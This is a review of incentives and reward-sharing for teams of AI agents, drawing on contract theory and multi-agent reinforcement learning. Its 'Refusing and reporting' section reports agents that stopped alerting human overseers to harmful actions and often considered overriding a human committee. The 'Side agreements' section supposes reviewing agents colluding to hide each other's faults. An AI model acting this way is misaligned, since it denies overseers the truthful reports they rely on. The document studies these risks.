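On 16 benchmarks that Zarov and colleagues kept out of training, the average score across all team sizes rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, a team with up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average lead across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points. Two other models that had not been trained in this system each did worse as teams than alone on 12 benchmarks.

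A team generates more text than one agent, so it might do better even if its members don't help each other. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately, and another copy of the model chose their best answer.

| Benchmark | One agent | Team of up to eight specialists | One agent, as many tokens as the team | Eight separate agents |
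|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Financial analysis (FrontierFinance) | 38.1% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

On the benchmarks where the team beat a single agent, giving that agent as many tokens as the team used recovered about four fifths of the total gain. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the team beat the eight separate agents by less than one percentage point. Cooperation therefore added little to accuracy overall, although it seems to have helped on professional tasks, where the work divides naturally.

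The clearer benefit was speed. Across 12 benchmarks, the team reached similar average scores but took about a third as long as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and just over half as long as the separate agents. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from records of the runs, assuming fixed processing speeds to exclude delays from busy servers.

These comparisons all use the model that had learned to work in teams. Jha and colleagues point out that Avalon-M1 doesn't establish an advantage over separate attempts by a model trained alone with the same budget. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and say they lacked the computing power to run it.

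### Cooperation in other games

Agents that learn to help under a common reward may behave differently when each player has its own payoff. In Zarov and colleagues' public goods game without punishment, contributions fell from 81% at step 100 of training to 31% at step 150 and only partly recovered.

Players began generously at every stage of training. At step 100, nobody contributed in the final round in 23% of groups, compared with 71% from step 150 onwards. But the average at the end of training was about the same as at step 50, so it declined only relative to the peak at step 100. The results are better evidence that cooperation was unstable without punishment than that training steadily reduced it.

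The decline was steadier in the stag hunt, in which each of eight players chose between a guaranteed payoff (the hare) and a larger one (the stag) available only if at least six players chose it. The proportion choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. Players increasingly wrote about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but openly self-interested language did not increase.

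The average hides differences between groups. If every player had independently chosen the stag 56% of the time, at least six would have done so in about 24% of rounds, but the groups succeeded in 49%. Some groups therefore probably kept hunting together while others settled on the hare. Malenfant's game similarly has two equilibria, one in which both agents help and one in which both refuse.

In a game between two teams, the players became less hostile but not more generous to everyone. They spent 56% of their tokens against the other team at step 50 but only 10–12% near the end. They spent most of the difference on themselves or their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited all eight players.

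An agent trained on a common team reward will help its teammates even if it maximises only its own reward, because that reward rises with the team's output. Such an agent doesn't need to value its teammates' gains for their own sake, and it may refuse to help in a game where each player gets a separate payoff. The results are compatible with this explanation, but they come from one training run and don't test it directly.

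### Refusing and reporting

Zarov and colleagues also ran three scenarios in which the agents faced a harmful action and could report it to a human overseer. They ran these 30 times at each of ten stages of training. The agents almost always refused to take the action throughout training, but in two of the three scenarios their reporting declined and stayed low.

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting to humans |
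|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent took control | Every run at step 50; at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% refused at every stage | 68% of agents at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at the end |
| Joining a cyberattack | No agent took part | 77% of runs at step 50, 20% at step 100, none at the end |

The agents usually still recognised the problem. At every stage of the control scenario, 88% to 98% of agents considered overriding the committee, but none did. In the cyberattack scenario, agents considered alerting the human evaluators in at least 97% of runs through step 180, but in only 70% at the end. The agents that pressed the others to join used a different version of the model in the last three stages, so the results from those stages are not fully comparable with the earlier ones.

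Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team. This fits the inequality for helping. The team's reward does not include an overseer's gain, so *s* is zero, and there is no bonus for reporting, so *p* is zero too. Under a deadline, writing a report still takes time that the team needs for its task.

They did not test this explanation, and the safety-report scenario doesn't fit it easily. Reporting there returned to 68% at step 190 before falling again, although training still did not reward it. The team reward may not be the cause, since a model trained alone on the same tasks would also have had no reward for reporting. Distinguishing these explanations would require one comparison run with a single agent and another that rewarded reports to humans.

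## Contracts that combine own and others' output

A principal that sees a separate result for each task can pay each agent one rate for its own result and another for a teammate's. Itoh worked out in 1991 when the second rate is worth paying.

### Itoh's model

Two agents have one task each. Each agent chooses an effort *a* on its own task and an amount of help *h* on the other's, and the result of a task depends on its owner's effort, the teammate's help and luck. The principal sees both results but not the effort or help, so the contract can base each agent's pay only on the two results. Each agent chooses the *a* and *h* that suit it best, given what it expects the other to do. The agents dislike risk, so the principal has to compensate them for uncertain pay.

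The principal's choice of contract also determines how the agents divide the work. An agent specialises in its own task if its pay doesn't depend on the other agent's result, but helps with the other task if its pay rises steeply enough with that result. Itoh calls this helping "teamwork".

In his paper on hierarchical organizations, Itoh uses a simpler version in which pay is linear:

pay = *α* × own result + *β* × teammate's result + a fixed amount.

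An agent's payoff is its average pay, minus its cost of effort, minus a cost of risk proportional to the variance of its pay. If luck affects the two tasks independently and with equal variance, the cost of risk is proportional to *α*² + *β*². The fixed amount only moves money between the principal and the agent, so the best contract maximises output minus the costs of effort and risk.

In this version, teamwork is optimal if luck is independent across tasks, extra effort on a task brings diminishing returns, and the first bit of help adds almost no burden for an agent, however hard it already works. Suppose the principal raises *β* slightly above zero. The agent helps a little, with negligible added burden and risk. Its teammate free-rides by working less on the task. But a teammate who works less is cheaper to motivate, and Itoh shows that this saving outweighs the loss.

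Holmström and Milgrom reached the opposite conclusion by assuming a different cost of effort. In their model, an agent's cost depends only on its total effort, so helping another agent takes effort away from its own task. If there are many small tasks and luck is independent across them, the principal should never put two agents on the same task, because both would bear its risk.

### Why a little help can be worse than none

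Itoh's 1991 article also shows that the principal wants either a clear division of labour or substantial teamwork, rather than something in between. The choice is "non-convex", meaning that a mixture of two good arrangements can be worse than either.

In an invented example, each unit of own effort (*a*) or help (*h*) adds 30 to the result of a task. Effort costs an agent *a*²/2 + *h*²/2 + *d* × *a* × *h*, where *d* measures how much own work and help compete, as in Drago and Garvey's model. The example sets *d* to 0.5 and the cost of risk to 300 × (*α*² + *β*²). All figures are per agent, and the shares in each row are close to optimal for that amount of help.

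| Help | Own effort | *α* | *β* | Output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.60 | 0 | 540 | 162 | 108 | 270 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 510 | 136.5 | 117.75 | 255.75 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 540 | 126 | 123 | 291 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 600 | 150 | 150 | 300 |

One unit of help leaves the principal and agents worse off than none, and ten units are best. An agent that is already working finds even its first unit of help burdensome, so it gives none until *β* exceeds *d* × *α*. To get any help, the principal must therefore raise *β* from zero to almost 0.3, and the agent bears the risk of a second task in return for very little. Further help adds little to this initial cost, and about 2.6 units of help are enough to recover it.

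If *d* were zero, there would be no entry cost. One unit of help would add 30 to output and cost 0.50 in effort and 0.33 in risk, so even a little help would be worthwhile. This is Itoh's condition for teamwork.

An agent trained to maximise its average reward is indifferent to risk, so the principal can set both *α* and *β* to 1. Each agent then supplies 20 units of own effort and 20 of help, for a net gain of 600, and small amounts of help are no longer worse than none. The threshold remains, however, and with a weight of 1 on an agent's own output, any weight below 0.5 on its teammate's output produces no help in this example. An experiment with only weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on the teammate's output would wrongly suggest that rewarding agents for others' output doesn't work.

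The example also assumes that agents can pay to take part. In the last row, the two shares add up to 1, so the agents receive all the output, and the principal earns money only by charging each agent a fee of up to 300. Limited liability, which means that an agent's pay can't fall below zero, rules this out. Suppose the agents are indifferent to risk but receive only their shares, with no fee. A principal that wants no help then does best with *α* at 0.50, and keeps 225 per agent. If it wants each agent to do both kinds of work, it keeps at most 150. Even with *d* at zero, the two arrangements only tie. So whether teamwork is worthwhile can depend on whether the reward is a number in a training program, which can be negative, or compute that the principal has to give up.

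### When unmeasured help suffers

Sometimes the principal can't measure the result of help. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that tying pay closely to measured output can then draw effort away from the unmeasured work, so that a weaker tie is better for both the principal and the agent.

Suppose an agent in the example has an inclination to help, from its training or instructions, worth 6 to it per unit of help. With an own-output share of 0.2, it supplies 4 units of own effort and 4 of help. At 0.3, it supplies 8 and 2, and at 0.4, 12 and 0. If each unit of help is worth 90 to the team, three times as much as a unit of own effort, total output falls from 480 to 420 to 360 as the share rises, even though the agent's total effort increases from 8 to 10 to 12.

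This result requires only that an agent's own work and its help to others draw on the same limited resource, such as a fixed token budget. It holds even if agents are not risk-averse and do not dislike effort.

### Comparison or cooperation

So far, we have assumed that luck affects the two tasks independently. When the same luck affects both, relative pay can filter some of it out and so reduce the agents' risk. But relative pay makes *β* negative, which discourages help and encourages sabotage.

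Itoh calculates where the balance lies. With separate costs for own work and help, *β* is positive when the correlation between the two tasks' luck is below

1/(*r* × *σ*₁ × *m*₂) + *m*₁/*m*₂,

where *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and *σ*₁ is the standard deviation of luck on its own task. Each *m* measures how hard it is to motivate the agent on a task, and equals the standard deviation of that task's luck times the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. With *r*, *σ*₁ and *m*₁ all at 1 and *m*₂ at 4, the threshold is 0.5. If a unit of effort adds 1 to output and both tasks have the same variance, the best *β* is 0.20 at zero correlation, nothing at 0.5 and −0.16 at 0.8. When the two tasks are about equally hard to motivate, the threshold can exceed 1, and teamwork is then best at any correlation.

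Comparing agents' results becomes more attractive if the principal can keep the agents apart, because then they can't sabotage each other. A program can easily do this by giving each agent its own copy of the files, but this also stops the agents from helping each other. Kvaløy and Olsen (2023) studied performance measures that a court could not verify, and likewise found that cooperative incentives tend to be better when the agents' results are negatively correlated.

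For agents indifferent to risk, *r* is zero and the threshold is infinite, so this argument for comparison fails. Developers may still want to remove shared luck when training agents, because it obscures the effect of an agent's actions. They can do so without making teammates rivals by comparing a team with other teams that attempted the same task, as Zarov and colleagues did.

A fixed budget is another reason to make agents compete. In *Luce contracts*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024) study a principal who can spend its budget only on rewards, such as a grant that it would otherwise lose. Each agent has an independent task that succeeds or fails. Any optimal contract divides the whole budget among the agents that succeed. Paying a fixed bonus for each success, or paying only when everyone succeeds, sometimes leaves part of the budget unspent, and the principal could have used that money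 to encourage more effort.

A reserved block of compute resembles a fixed reward budget, but the tasks in a software team are rarely independent. Suppose two agents split the budget equally if both succeed. If only one succeeds, it gets the whole budget. An agent that has finished its own task would then lose half the budget by rescuing its teammate's. The proof that competition is best doesn't cover this case, because the agents in the model can't help each other.

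Agents may also care about each other's payoffs. *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences* (Ray and Weretka, 2024) finds that when they do, the best contracts lean towards making agents succeed or fail together and away from tournaments, especially in larger teams. This could apply to a model such as Fable 5. However, Fable 5 helped scripted partners far more readily than copies of itself, so a principal would need to check that its concern for others persists under the planned contract.

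### Repeated dealings

Agents that work together repeatedly can discipline each other. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) shows that when a principal makes use of this, the best contract resembles ordinary team pay, with modest rewards for joint results.

Suppose two agents have separate tasks. In each round, an agent can work at a cost of 2 or shirk at no cost. A task succeeds 80% of the time if its agent works and 40% if it shirks. To make both agents work in a single round, the principal can pay each agent 5 if its own task succeeds, or 6.25 if both tasks succeed. Either way, each agent earns 4 on average.

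When the agents can see each other's effort and interact indefinitely, each can threaten to shirk forever if the other shirks once. If each round is worth 90% as much to them as the one before, this threat lowers the joint bonus needed from 6.25 to 4.31 and average pay to 2.76. The threat can't lower the individual bonus needed, because an agent paid only for its own success loses nothing when the other shirks.

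Relative pay does worse when agents interact repeatedly. If an agent earns a bonus only when it succeeds and the other fails, the principal must offer a bonus of 25 to get each agent to work in a single round. Each agent then nets 2 if both work and 6 if both shirk. Two agents that meet repeatedly could therefore gain by agreeing to shirk, and each could enforce the agreement by threatening to go back to work.

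Arya, Fellingham and Glover describe a similar advantage of joint pay in *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*. In one of their examples, paying each manager based on both managers' results is optimal even though the principal has a separate, uncorrelated measure for each. Joint pay gives each manager a reason to monitor the other and a way to punish them.

None of this requires agents to dislike risk, but they must expect to work together again. A language-model agent that exists for one task and keeps no memory can neither punish a teammate later nor fear punishment. Cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is the last. With a joint bonus of 4.31, both shirk in that round whatever happened before, so the threat of punishment can't deter shirking in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The principal can preserve the advantage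 by keeping the same agents together, with their records, for an uncertain number of tasks. In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, repetition likewise encouraged much less cooperation when partners kept changing.

### Contracts for unknown actions

*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) drops Itoh's assumption that the principal knows everything the agents could do. In its model, the principal knows some of the agents' possible actions, suspects there are others, and judges a contract by the worst result it could produce.

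In a 2017 draft, Dai and Toikka show how badly a tournament can do by this standard. Suppose the agent with the higher output receives a bonus of 10, and the two split it if they tie. Each agent also has an action, unknown to the principal, that takes no effort and beats any action the principal knows about, such as claiming credit for its teammate's code. If both agents do this, neither produces anything. When both use only known actions, at least one of them expects no more than 5 and can get 10 by switching to the hidden action. The other then does best by switching too. The only equilibrium is for both to use the hidden action, so the principal pays 10 for no output.

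To avoid this, the contract has to make the agents' payments rise and fall together in fixed proportion, so that no agent can gain at a teammate's expense. If the agents divide exactly what they produce, each one must get a fixed share of the total value. Fixed shares also give the best guarantee to a separate principal that keeps the remainder.

In the numerical example of teamwork, an agent that secretly moved a unit of credit from its teammate's task to its own would gain *α* − *β*. The gain is 0.60 without help, 0.10 in the row with six units of help, and zero when both shares are 0.50. Principals that fear this therefore have a reason to pay for total output even when they can measure each agent's results.

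These contracts still suffer from free-riding. The guarantee is positive only if the actions the principal knows about are productive enough, and a small surplus over the agents' costs isn't sufficient.

Dai and Toikka's model fits AI agents better than most models in contract theory. It assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and can't receive negative pay. Designers, like the principal in the model, also often fail to foresee how a trained agent will earn its reward. The assumption that the principal can't learn fits less well. A designer who reads the agents' records can discover an unforeseen strategy and change the contract, so preparing for the worst case may give up too much output to guard against actions that never occur.

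Kambhampati extends the argument to agents whose tasks don't affect each other, and cites a company that seems to follow it. There, 3,287 of 3,795 salespeople who worked alone had contracts that tied their pay to joint performance. One explanation is that the principal was uncertain about what actions the salespeople could take, but the pay records alone can't confirm this.

### Who should get the strongest incentives

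Two identical agents can have identical contracts, but in a larger team some agents affect their colleagues more than others do. Suppose a tester and two programmers each add 1 to output per unit of effort, and an effort of *e* reduces an agent's payoff by *e*²/2. The principal gives away 60% of the output. Without spillovers, output is 0.60 whether all three receive 20%, or the tester receives 30% and each programmer 15%. Now suppose each unit of the tester's effort also raises each programmer's productivity by 1, and each unit of a programmer's effort does the same for the tester. Output is then 0.98 with equal shares and 1.04 with unequal shares, because the tester works harder and this makes both programmers' effort more worthwhile.

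Dasaratha and colleagues derive a general condition for the best contract. In their main case, this contract makes the product of three quantities the same for every agent that receives incentive pay: how much a little more of the agent's effort adds to performance, how far its incentives spread to productive teammates (its "centrality"), and how strongly it responds to extra pay.

How unequal pay should be depends on whether agents can replace one another. If they easily can, the principal should concentrate pay on the most productive agents, but if the team needs everyone's contribution, pay should be more equal. Strengthening an agent's links to others in the network sometimes lowers its optimal pay once the principal adjusts everyone's contracts.

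*Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila, 2026) models a firm in which a colleague's effort makes a worker's own effort easier. The firm should give the strongest incentives to central workers, those with the most direct and indirect influence, only when output is risky enough. Otherwise, it should favour workers who are closer to the people they influence. If the product needs several modules and fails when any one of them does, the strongest incentives should go to workers who influence colleagues in small teams that receive little influence from elsewhere.

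The case for favouring the most central worker in this model depends on workers disliking risk, so it presumably doesn't apply to agents that don't. Dasaratha and colleagues' condition doesn't depend on risk aversion, because limited liability already makes incentives expensive for their principal, but it does depend on agents responding to pay. An agent that helps regardless of its payoff, as Fable 5 did with scripted partners, should receive no incentive pay, however central it is. And where a training program can freely copy the full reward to every agent, the principal has no scarce incentives to allocate.

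### Side agreements

Agents may also make agreements among themselves. Itoh compares contracts with and without these agreements, assuming that agents always keep their promises to each other.

Side agreements between agents can help the principal when the agents see each other's effort and the principal doesn't. In the earlier example with no help, each agent had a 0.60 share of its own task and worked 18 units. Suppose the principal instead gives both agents 0.30 of each task. Acting separately, each would work only 9 units. But if they can agree on effort and check it, they will choose what is best for the pair. Together they still receive 0.60 of each task, so both work 18 units as before. Spreading the risk over two tasks halves the cost of risk per agent from 108 to 54, which raises the net gain per agent from 270 to 324.

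If the agreement fails, each agent works 9 units and the net gain falls to 175.50, well below what the ordinary contract would have produced. The principal therefore relies on the agents' ability to enforce the agreement between themselves. It also cannot use relative pay, because agents that can make deals will not compete against each other.

When agents can see only what the principal sees, deals between them don't benefit the principal. The agents can use such deals only to insure each other against bad results, which weakens the contract's incentives. Shared logs may put many software teams in this position. An agent working on the same code might still judge a teammate's effort better than a principal reading the log, in which case deals between the agents could be useful.

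Agreements about help and joint tasks benefit the principal if luck is sufficiently independent across agents and the agents have similar costs and attitudes to risk. Copies of one model are unusually similar in these respects. But the benefit in Itoh's model comes from reducing the cost of risk, so it disappears if the agents don't mind risk. The savings from repeated dealings can remain because they don't depend on risk aversion.

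Side agreements hurt the principal when agents use them to conceal information. Itoh describes a model by Tirole in which a supervisor sometimes finds evidence of how productive a worker is, and the two can agree to hide it. The principal can write a contract that gives them no reason to hide it, but the principal then ends up with less than if they could make no side agreements. It may prefer to ignore the supervisor's reports and follow fixed rules.

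In a software team, a reviewing agent could agree to pass a teammate's weak code in return for a lenient review of its own code. This deal requires only that both agents gain from hiding the faults and expect each other to keep quiet, so it can happen even if neither is risk-averse. Letting agents coordinate their effort is therefore safer when neither supplies the evidence the principal uses to set their rewards.

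## Setting the weight on others' reward in trained agents

When agents learn from a numerical reward, the designer can decide how much each one gains from the others' success. The standard formula gives an agent

reward = (1 − *w*) × own reward + *w* × team average.

At *w* = 0 each agent keeps its own reward, and at *w* = 1 every agent receives the team's average reward. Since that average includes the agent's own reward, in a team of *n* its own reward has a weight of 1 − *w* + *w*/*n*, and each teammate's reward has a weight of *w*/*n*.

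Suppose an agent can give up 2 units of its own reward to raise a teammate's by 5. The cost is now part of the reward, so the team shares it too. Helping pays when

*w* > *n* × *c*/(*b* + (*n* − 1) × *c*),

which is 10/13, or about 0.77, in a team of five. As in Itoh's contracts, a small weight on others' results may produce no help at all.

The weight also affects how quickly agents learn. The last column of this table shows how many attempts, relative to *w* = 0, an agent needs to detect that a skill improves its own results. The calculation assumes that the five agents' results vary independently and by the same amount.

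| *w* | Weight on own result | Weight on each teammate's | Helper's gain | Attempts needed to learn an individual skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −2.00 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −1.22 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 5 |

A weight of 0.3 adds hardly any noise but doesn't make helping worthwhile. At 0.8, helping is barely worthwhile, and the gain is so small that training would need about 65 times as many attempts to detect it as at *w* = 1. A designer who wants agents to be both individually skilled and helpful therefore has a reason to start with a low weight and raise it later.

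### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI set this weight when training OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the weight "team spirit". They raised it from 0.3 to 1.0 over about ten months of training. A low value early on made the updates to the model less noisy, so each agent received a clearer signal about its own part in a fight. They ultimately wanted the whole team to succeed, which corresponds to a weight of 1.

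In a second run, which took about two months, the researchers began raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13. They planned to raise it later to 1.0, but the agents reached the original system's level of skill before then. The agents therefore didn't need a fully common reward to reach that level, at least with the other settings used.

Even at zero team spirit, these agents had some common interest, because all five received the reward for winning the game or destroying an enemy building. Team spirit affected only rewards that went to individuals, such as those for collecting gold or staying alive.

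Berner and colleagues also compared fixed weights in smaller runs. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Agents with a weight of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but agents with a weight of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected a weight of 1.0 to be best later in training, but these runs were too short to test that. They also lacked the resources to repeat every run.

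### The least transfer that makes helping pay

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of its own reward an agent can keep and still have a reason to help in social dilemmas where each agent makes one choice. Every agent keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. This is the standard formula in another form, with *s* equal to 1 − *w* + *w*/*n*. The reward is fully common when *s* = 1/*n*, because each agent then keeps the same share of its own reward as it gives to each teammate.

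The largest *s* that resolves the dilemma is the game's self-interest level. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. This is stricter than requiring mutual help to be an equilibrium, where helping only has to be an agent's best choice when the others also help.

Take two agents with *b* = 5 and *c* = 2. The helper bears *s* of its own loss and receives 1 − *s* of its partner's gain, so helping pays when

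5 × (1 − *s*) > 2 × *s*, or *s* < 5/7.

An agent that keeps 70% of its reward loses 1.40 by helping and receives 1.50 from its partner, so it helps. One that keeps 75% loses 1.50 and receives 1.25, so it doesn't. If the loss were effort not counted in the reward, the helper would bear all of it, and would help only if *s*, the share of its reward it keeps, were below 0.6.

As the number of agents, *n*, grows, the helper receives a smaller share of each teammate's result. The upper limit on an agent's weight on its own result becomes *b*/(*b* + (*n* − 1) × *c*). Equivalently, that weight can be at most *b*/*c*, or 2.5, times its weight on each teammate's result.

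| Agents | Largest share an agent can keep if it divides the rest equally | Equivalent *w* | Largest share if it pays only its one helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The last column applies to a ring in which each agent can help only the next one. Sharing reward with agents that can't help is wasteful, so each agent should pass 2/7 of its reward to the one that can help it and keep the rest, regardless of the ring's size. Similarly, a programmer on a software team might share part of its reward with the tester who checks its code. If every agent affects every other equally, choosing which agents to share with doesn't let agents keep more of their reward.

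Willis and colleagues also studied a circle in which every agent affects all the others, but the effect halves with each step of distance. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, agents can keep 5/13 of their rewards and split the rest between their two neighbours, even in a very large circle. The rewards an agent receives from its neighbours are enough to make it cooperate, and more distant agents benefit without giving it any of theirs.

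These transfers need no reward from outside the pair. If both agents help, each earns 3 both before and after the transfers, because the transfers cancel out. They require a reward that both agents value equally and an agreement that neither can break. A training program meets both conditions automatically, but independently owned agents might not. In some dilemmas, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway would do better by refusing the agreement.

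Equal transfers of reward also can't settle who should help when the team needs help from only some of its members. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the total reward is highest if exactly two players cooperate. Equal transfers can make each outcome with two cooperators an equilibrium, but the players still have to decide which two will cooperate. Unequal transfers can settle this if the players choose the two in advance.

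### Thresholds in games played over time

In longer games, agents can cooperate to different degrees, and the costs and benefits of an act may appear much later, so researchers can't read *b* and *c* from a table of payoffs. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold by training agents instead. They began with agents that kept all their own rewards, then lowered *s* in steps, training the agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. The threshold was the largest *s* at which the agents' total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any setting. If agents that have learned to act selfishly switch to cooperating at that threshold, agents with other starting behaviour would probably learn to cooperate there too.

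The study trained agents in three games from Melting Pot and repeated the training five times. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some in each patch. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. In Externality Mushrooms, different mushrooms reward the agent that eats them, all the agents, or all the other agents.

| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Equivalent *w* | Team total just above the threshold and at it |
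|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 295 and 540 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 4,173 and 4,613 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None found | None | Sharing rewards did not raise the total |

For *b* = 5, *c* = 2 and seven agents, the simple model gives a limit of 5/17, or 0.29, which is close to the Commons Harvest result. Agents in these games must therefore give others' rewards a large weight before they cooperate reliably, though a smaller one than a fully common reward would give.

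The threshold for Clean Up is less certain. Willis and colleagues rejected *s* = 0.29 because its total was significantly worse at the 0.10 level (*p* = 0.06). At the more common 0.05 level, they would have accepted it, and the two games would have had the same threshold.

In Clean Up, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' harvest. Rewarding each agent only for its own output discourages this kind of specialised help.

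The game Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma by the paper's definition. Eating a mushroom that rewards everyone makes more of that type grow, so even a selfish agent gains from eating it in the long run. Agents discovered this when they started training alone and gained companions one at a time, but not when they trained in the full group from the start. Low cooperation in such a game is a failure of learning, and putting more weight on others' rewards doesn't fix it.

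### When a mixture beats a common reward

If agents always found the best policy for their reward, no mixture could produce a higher team total than a common reward, because maximizing the common reward also maximizes the total. A mixture can do better only because agents learn more from it. Willis and colleagues found some evidence of this in a further test where agents that had practised alone joined a full group. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, training at the estimated threshold gave better results than training with the fully common reward. Agents with somewhat more self-interest also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

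Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) had earlier compared 21 mixtures of rewards in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*. They trained each agent on a weighted sum of its own reward, the average reward of its team and the average reward of the whole population, which they call the system. The three weights added up to 1. Six agents played a version of Clean Up in three teams of two, with eight training runs for each mixture.

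| Own weight | Team weight | System weight | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Putting a weight of 0.2 on an agent's own reward raised the average by 33% over the fully common reward, while completely selfish agents did worst.

The agents' division of work explains this result. Under the common reward, four agents typically cleaned the river and two picked apples. Each agent received a sixth of the value of every apple, so a cleaner gained no more from picking an apple itself than from another agent picking it. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward, an agent received a third of the value of each apple it picked, twice as much as before. Two cleaners then became pickers, and the remaining two kept the river clean enough for all six agents. The cleaners still had a reason to clean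 because each received 0.13 for every apple that another agent picked.

Radke and colleagues describe a typical run with the better mixture, in which four pickers collected about 600 apples each. Averaged over all the agents, that would be about 400 apples each, well above the reported average of 305.5, so other runs must have gone less well.

This mixture makes an agent's own reward count 2.5 times as much as each other agent's. In the later seven-agent experiment by Willis and colleagues, the same ratio was slightly more selfish than the estimated threshold for Clean Up, and a ratio of 2 gave the highest total reward. The two experiments used different versions of the game, but both support giving each other agent's reward a high weight that is still less than the agent's own.

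Too much weight on an agent's own reward brings back free-riding. In the last row of the table, only one of the three teams settled into a cleaner and a picker. Another agent cleaned part of the time but also tried to rely on the first cleaner's work. When Radke and colleagues raised the team weight to 0.8, two of the teams learned to divide the work, and the average reward rose by 20%.

The size of the group that shares a reward also matters. The paper's second experiment divided 25 agents into five teams and paired them at random in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating raised the partner's payoff by 5 and lowered the agent's own by 1, 2 or 3. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the average of all 25. If cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1, its weighted reward falls by 0.07, because its partner's gain is averaged over 25 agents. If it puts the 0.8 on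 the average of its team of five instead, cooperating with a teammate raises its weighted reward by 0.44. When the trained agents kept some weight on their own reward, they cooperated more with a high weight on the team's reward than with a high weight on the whole group's.

When the whole weight was on the team and the cost was 1, almost all the agents also cooperated with outsiders, even though this lowered their own reward by 0.20. Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong reward for cooperating with teammates led agents to cooperate in other encounters too. Because the loss was small, the agents may have been slow to unlearn the habit. A fully common reward gave every agent a direct incentive to cooperate with everyone, and the agents learned to do so. A mixture could not improve on this, because the choice was simple and no agent needed to specialise.

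### Preferences about how to do the work

Individual rewards can also reflect how each agent prefers to do a shared task. In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) combine these preferences with the task reward in a weighted sum. They prove that agents can reach an equilibrium with the best possible task reward even when their preferences don't fully match the task.

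Suppose two coding agents each receive a task reward of 10 if they write their parts in the same language and nothing otherwise. Each also gets 3 for using the language it prefers. If an agent puts a weight of 0.8 on the task reward and 0.2 on its own preference, matching its partner is worth 8 and using its preferred language is worth 0.6. It will therefore match its partner even when it prefers another language, as it would at any task weight above 3/13. If both agents prefer Rust, their preferences can help them settle on a language, since the task reward alone gives them no reason to choose one over another.

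According to Radke and colleagues, groups in this earlier work's experiments also did best when agents kept some selfish preferences about how to complete the task. That resembles their own finding in Clean Up, but the mechanism may differ, since an agent that prefers one of two equally good methods takes nothing from a teammate.

The best weights may differ between agents too. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a two-agent example in which the team reward favours different positions for the two agents, and two further rewards pull them towards +1 and −1. If both agents put the same weights on these two rewards, the best team return is −1.5625. Giving each agent suitable weights of its own raises the return to −1.50, but swapping those weights between the agents lowers it to −1.75. Different weights therefore help when they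 match what each agent contributes, and can do harm when they don't.

Designers seldom know the right weights in advance, so researchers have tried to learn them during training. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) does this for Radke and colleagues' weights on own, team and system reward. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a fixed preference for the team and adjusts each agent's individual preferences according to their effect on learning. The fixed preference is an important safeguard, because an agent that could choose its weights to maximise its own reward might give no weight to the others' reward.

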